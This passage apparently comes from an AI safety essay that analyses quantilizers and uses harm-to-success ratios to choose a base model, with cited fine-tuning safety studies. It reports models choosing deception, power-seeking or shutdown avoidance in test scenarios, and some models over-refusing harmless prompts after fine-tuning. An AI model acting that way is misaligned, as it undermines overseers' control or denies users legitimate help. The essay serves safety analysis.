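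When q is at least g, a quantilizer picks a good response with probability g/q. To reach a success rate s, which can't be smaller than g, the operator sets q = g/s, so the ceiling on expected harm, h/q, becomes s·h/g. At a given success rate, the ceiling therefore depends on the base model only through the ratio h/g. If fine-tuning cuts h tenfold, the ceiling halves when g falls fivefold and doubles when g falls twentyfold.

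### Putting a value on success and harm

The ratio ranks the bases, but it doesn't show whether any of them is worth using. For that the operator needs two more numbers, the benefit B of a good response and the cost K of one unit of harm. The worst-case net value of a quantilizer is

V = B·min(1, g/q) − K·h/q.

When q is below g, success is certain, and raising q only lowers the harm term. When q is above g, V equals (B·g − K·h)/q. If B·g exceeds K·h, V falls as q rises above g, so the best choice is q = g, where V = B − K·h/g. If K·h exceeds B·g, V is negative at every q. Even a single unselected draw then does more harm than good on average, and selection can't be relied on to help.

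Suppose B is 1 and K is 20, so that one unit of harm cancels 20 good responses. The bases below are invented.

| Base | g | h | h/g | Value at q = g | Value at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Mildly narrowed | 0.005 | 0.000001 | 0.0002 | 0.996 | 0.498 |
| Severely narrowed | 0.00005 | 0.000001 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.003 |

Fine-tuning cut h a hundredfold in both narrowed models. An operator who kept q at 0.01 for every model would choose the pretrained one, although the mildly narrowed model is better once q drops to 0.005. The operator therefore has to set q separately for each base before comparing them. With h at 0.000001, the fine-tuned model is better than the pretrained one until g falls to 0.0002, and worth using until g falls to 0.00002.

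Changing K affects which bases are worth using, but not their order when each has its best q. The pretrained model breaks even at K = 200, the mildly narrowed one at 5,000 and the severely narrowed one at 50.

Some operators will not want to assign harm a numerical weight. They can instead set a limit t on expected harm, so q must be at least h/t and the guaranteed success rate can be at most t·g/h. With t = 0.001, the pretrained model succeeds 20% of the time, the mildly narrowed one always, and the severely narrowed one 5% of the time. The models rank in the same order as before because g/h determines the ranking in both cases.

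Each draw also lowers utility by some amount c. A quantilizer needs at least about 1/q draws, so the best value is roughly B − (K·h + c)/g, where c has the same effect as extra base harm. With c = 0.00001, sampling lowers the value by 0.0005 for the pretrained model, 0.002 for the mildly narrowed one and 0.2 for the severely narrowed one.

Best-of-N does somewhat worse in the worst case, because it can fail to draw any good response. Its best N is about (1/g)·ln(B·g/(K·h)). This is 115 for the pretrained model, 1,100 for the mildly narrowed one and 18,000 for the severely narrowed one, and the corresponding values are about 0.67, 0.97 and 0.23. Best-of-N is also worth using only if B·g exceeds K·h.

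### How far the comparison depends on its assumptions

#### Harm that has nothing to do with the score

The ceiling h/q covers the worst case, in which all the harm is among the top-scoring responses. If harm is unrelated to the score, selection leaves expected harm near h at any q, and all three bases are worth at least 0.998 at q = g. The severely narrowed base still needs 400 times as many samples as the pretrained one, and at q = 0.01 it succeeds only 0.5% of the time. In this case, coverage matters much more than a further reduction in h.

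An operator can check where a real base falls between these extremes by scoring harmful responses drawn from it. If 10% of them score in the top 1%, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes harm ten times as common rather than a hundred times. The pretrained model would then be worth 0.98 at that q instead of 0.80. But this check only covers harms that somebody has recognized, while the ceiling's main advantage is that it also covers unrecognized ones.

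#### Prompts that differ

Suppose half of the prompts have g = 0.0398 and no harm, while the other half have g = 0.0002 and h = 0.0002. The averages are 0.02 and 0.0001, the same as for the pretrained model above, and calculating from them gives a value of 0.90. But h/g is 1 on the second half. An operator who sets q = g on every prompt gets a worst-case value of 1 on the first half and −19 on the second, or −9 on average. The best single q for all prompts gives 0.45, while answering only the first half gives 0.5. The operator should therefore calculate h/g for each type of prompt and be prepared to refuse some types.

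Prompts can differ in language. For *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) built harmful prompts in dozens of languages by translating templates and filling in the details. On one of their two test sets, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model after SFT complied with none of the English prompts, but with 5.6% on average across 44 languages. An h measured in English would be far too low for an operator with users worldwide.

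The risk also depends on the number of prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) separates worst-query risk, the highest probability of a behavior on any of n prompts, from aggregate risk, the chance that the behavior appears at least once when the model responds once to each of the n prompts. The mildly narrowed base has a harm ceiling of 0.0002 at q = g. If every harmful response counts as a harm of 1, that ceiling allows an average of two harmful responses in 10,000 prompts, and an aggregate risk of 86% if harm is equally likely on every prompt. With K = 20, this harm is small compared with the value of nearly 10,000 good responses. But 20 is the wrong value for K if one harmful response could ruin the whole project.

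#### An h too small to confirm

Showing that h is below 0.000001 at 95% confidence takes about three million samples with no harmful response, but the operator doesn't need to know h that precisely. Showing that the mildly narrowed model is worth using at all takes 3K/(B·g) harmless samples, which is 12,000, and showing that it beats the pretrained model takes 120,000. Showing that the severely narrowed model is worth using at all takes 1.2 million. At that model's true h, a harmful response would probably turn up among that many samples and force an even longer test. Narrowing therefore increases the number of samples the safety test needs by the same factor that it reduces g.

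Several methods reduce the number of samples needed. The reweighting method of Angell and colleagues can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, which would be enough for the pretrained model here. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how often behaviors occur on realistic prompts, loses resolution for sufficiently rare behaviors. The paper's method, RARETRAP, searches for revealing prompts with a second model, so it also works on models whose weights are secret. In tests on 12 models, it estimated how often prompts would cause severe resource consumption.

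All of these methods need a definition of the harm to look for. They can lower the estimate of a known part of h, but they provide no evidence about kinds of harm nobody has thought to test.

#### A wrong utility estimate

Suppose the base also gives a probability d to faulty responses that score as high as the good ones. The best q is then g + d, and the value is (B·g − K·h)/(g + d). If d is 0.02 for the pretrained model, its value falls from 0.90 to 0.45. If fine-tuning leaves d at 0.02, the mildly narrowed model's value is only 0.20, despite its much lower h/g. It would beat the pretrained model only if its d were about 0.006 or less. An operator with a mediocre scorer should therefore measure g, h and how much fine-tuning has reduced d.

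Drawing more samples doesn't solve this, and Huang and colleagues proved that with best-of-N it can make the result worse. A sensible check is to have a person grade some accepted responses at two values of q. If the smaller q doesn't improve the grades, it only adds risk.

### How much fine-tuning has lowered harm in practice

The hundredfold fall in h is the most optimistic number in the example. Published safety scores for the same model before and after SFT mostly show smaller reductions in harm, and some show none.

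*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the technical report for a model family whose developers release every training stage, gives safety scores after SFT, after DPO and for the final models. It gives none for the pretrained models, so it can't show what SFT changed, but it does show that later training can undo some of the caution. The 7-billion-parameter Instruct model refused 80.9% of harmful jailbreak prompts from the WildJailbreak test after SFT, 72.5% after DPO and 69.1% at the end. Over the same stages, the share of harmless prompts in the same style that it answered rose from 88.1% to 98.0%. Its share of safe responses on HarmBench, a set of mostly direct harmful requests, rose from 87.7% to 94.9%. An operator who picks the SFT checkpoint for its calibration may therefore get a model that is safer than the final one on one test, less safe on another and more likely to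 refuse useful work.

Other papers test pretrained models, but not in the same way as tuned ones. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) have pretrained models continue the opening of a harmful text and send tuned models harmful requests. That suits their question about the timing of safety data, but because the tests differ, dividing one score by the other doesn't give the ratio of h before and after tuning.

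Two studies each ran the same tests on models before and after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Latif and colleagues found that SFT reduced Olmo 3's unsafe answers 13-fold on one set of harmful requests and sevenfold on the other. Neuwinger and colleagues tested the effect of the developers' own SFT on Olmo 3 and two versions of Apertus, another open model. They used AyaRT, a set of multilingual attacks, and PolyTox, a multilingual test for toxic text. Lower scores on both mean safer output. They also used OR-Bench, which counts refusals of prompts that are supposed to be harmless.

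| Model | AyaRT | PolyTox | GSM8K accuracy | OR-Bench refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.7 → 6.8 | 45.9 → 13.3 | 75.4% → 77.1% | 3.0% → 10.1% |
| Apertus 8B | 12.2 → 1.7 | 45.9 → 7.8 | 49.9% → 56.8% | 2.1% → 81.7% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 0.4 → 1.5 | 7.9 → 12.1 | 67.6% → 76.9% | 3.6% → 3.6% |

The older Apertus became six to seven times safer. Olmo 3 became safer on one test and slightly worse on the other, and the newer Apertus became worse on both, starting from much lower scores. Pretrained models can also look safer than they are, because a reply that doesn't address the request does no harm. On several other tests in the same study, the judge could score fewer than half of the pretrained Olmo 3's replies.

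After SFT, the older Apertus refused more than four fifths of the OR-Bench prompts. Neuwinger and colleagues found that about 20% of the prompts are harmful, so some refusals were right, but most were not. On the prompts it wrongly refused, the SFT run that lowered h also made useful answers rarer. The refusal rate doesn't measure how much rarer they became, and a quantilizer could still work if one sample in 200 were useful.

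Much larger reductions are possible when the training data are mostly about safety. Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on their own safety data, which pairs harmful prompts with refusals and similar harmless prompts with answers. The model's scores on AyaRT and PolyTox fell more than twentyfold. Its GSM8K accuracy hardly changed, but its OR-Bench refusals rose from 2.1% to 23.0%.

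#### Harms that the safety data didn't cover

A quantilizer is supposed to protect against actions that score well on a legitimate task but do damage nobody asked for, whereas most of these tests measure compliance with harmful requests or toxic writing. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing for such actions. They wrote 4,174 scenarios in which an AI system chooses between two actions, one of which involves something like deception, seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and applied SFT on Olmo 3's instruction data, followed by DPO.

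On the main set of questions, the ordinary pretrained model chose the bad action 45% of the time. After SFT and DPO, with a prompt asking it to be helpful, honest and harmless, it still did so 34% of the time. A variant whose pretraining data included many stories of well-behaved AI systems started at 9% and became slightly worse after the same training. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the content of the safety data, which covers misuse and toxicity but not loss of control.

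This seriously weakens the case for an instruction-tuned base. Much the same data accompanied a roughly tenfold fall in unsafe answers from Olmo 3 but reduced these choices by only a quarter. The questions have two options, so the percentages aren't estimates of h, and small models answering written scenarios may behave differently in real work. The results are still a good reason to doubt that a better score on harmful requests means a similar fall in every other kind of harm.

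#### Fine-tuning that raises harm

SFT has no general tendency to make models safer. *No Safe Dose* (2026), for example, reports that fine-tuning seven image generators on about 3,000 attractive pictures, none of them unsafe, raised the rate of unsafe output in all seven, by 4.0 to 9.6 percentage points. The rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3% even in the model whose pretraining data contained no unsafe images.

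For language models, the evidence comes from further training of models that were already safe. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that three instruction-tuned models became substantially more harmful after one epoch on Dolly, an ordinary instruction dataset. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that a Llama model complied with more harmful requests the longer it trained on Dolly. One fine-tuned model in that study scolded the user for a prompt in one run and answered the same prompt with racist remarks in another. A company that adapts a safe assistant to its own work should therefore assume that h has changed and measure it again, with many samples per prompt.

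None of these studies measured harm on ordinary tasks, and none measured g on the same prompts, so the operator has to treat h as unknown and check how the decision changes with it. If fine-tuning cuts h tenfold from the pretrained model's 0.0001, the mildly narrowed model is worth 0.96 and is still better. If it cuts h by only a quarter, as in the two-option scenarios, that model is worth 0.70 and the pretrained one is better.

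### The objection that power and danger rise together

Adam Jermyn argues in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that quantilizing gives little advantage over sampling from the base distribution, because whatever makes a quantilizer more powerful also makes it more dangerous. With q near 1, a quantilizer acts like a random good person, who is very unlikely to take over the world and equally unlikely to solve quantum chemistry. With a small q, it picks responses that such a person would rarely give, some of which may come from imitating a brilliant biologist on their best day and others from imitating a deceptive AI that is pretending to be such a biologist.

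Taylor's paper includes a variant, "targeted-impact" quantilization, meant to soften this trade-off. According to MIRI's summary, it requires low impact only within a restricted domain that the designers specify. Jermyn couldn't see how it helps, since it appeared to lead to the same algorithm.

One commenter replied that a quantilizer is meant to be safer than systems that aren't generative models. The same commenter expects the statistical trade-off to matter less than a training distribution that was never safe, and suggests that training a second model on the selected outputs could avoid the extra computation that sampling requires. Another points out that the guarantee no longer holds if the hidden harm from an action has no upper limit. Jermyn agrees and doubts that useful limits exist.

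A third commenter proposes improving the base gradually by training the model on its own outputs, so that its typical output gets better. Jermyn prefers this to asking directly for superhuman work, but isn't reassured, because gradual improvement could still lead from the level of an average human to a very dangerous model. The harm bound supports his doubt. If each round trains the model to copy a quantilizer with q = 0.1 exactly, three rounds can make a harmful response 1,000 times as likely as it was originally, which is the same bound as for a single quantilizer with q = 0.001.

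For any one base, the objection is largely right, because lowering q towards g raises the success rate and the harm ceiling by the same factor. The ratio h/g determines the harm ceiling at a given success rate, and it can differ greatly between bases. At a 50% success rate, the harm ceiling is 0.0025 for the pretrained model in the example and 0.0001 for the mildly narrowed one. Lowering the harm ceiling without lowering the success rate therefore requires a better base, since no choice of q will improve the ratio.

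The objection becomes stronger on harder tasks. Raising the standard for a good response lowers g but leaves h unchanged, so the ratio worsens and only a larger benefit can compensate. When quality comes in degrees, selection also has quickly diminishing returns. *From Curiosity to Caution* includes a proof that, if quality is normally distributed, the best of N samples averages at most √(2·ln N) standard deviations above the mean. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 raises the expected best from about 2.5 standard deviations to 3.9, while the harm ceiling grows a hundredfold.

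The reply about unlimited hidden costs is harder to answer, because the ratio is only as accurate as the estimate of h. A catastrophe a million times as bad as a good response is beneficial, with a base probability of one in a billion, adds 0.001 to K·h, which takes 0.2 off the worst-case value at g = 0.005. No realistic number of samples would reveal it. For tasks where such a catastrophe is possible, the operator needs another protection that limits how much damage any response can do, such as a sandbox or a person who approves each action.

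### Choosing what to do

The table gives a decision for each situation, with examples that use B = 1 and K = 20. The operator should use the lowest value of g and the highest value of h that the samples support. Deciding separately for each type of prompt is best, because a model that is a good base for clearing disk space may be a poor one for changing access rights.

| Decision | When it fits | Example |
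|---|---|---|
| Accept the base | g is at least as large as the planned q, and K·h/q is small compared with B | g = 0.02, h = 0.000001 and q = 0.01 give a value of 0.998 |
| Change q | K·h is well below B·g, but q is far from g, and the sampling budget allows q = g | With g = 0.005 and h = 0.000001, lowering q from 0.01 to 0.005 raises the value from 0.498 to 0.996 |
| Widen the model | g is too small for the budget, or K·h/g uses up much of B, and widening raises g by a larger factor than h | With g = 0.00005 and h = 0.000001, ten times the g and three times the h raise the value from 0.60 to 0.88 |
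| Use a broader base | Another model or an earlier checkpoint has a lower h/g on the same prompts | The pretrained model (0.90) instead of the severely narrowed one (0.60) |
| Decline the task | K·h is at least as large as B·g for every available base, or the tests can't rule this out | g = 0.00005 and h = 0.00001 give a value of −3 at q = g |
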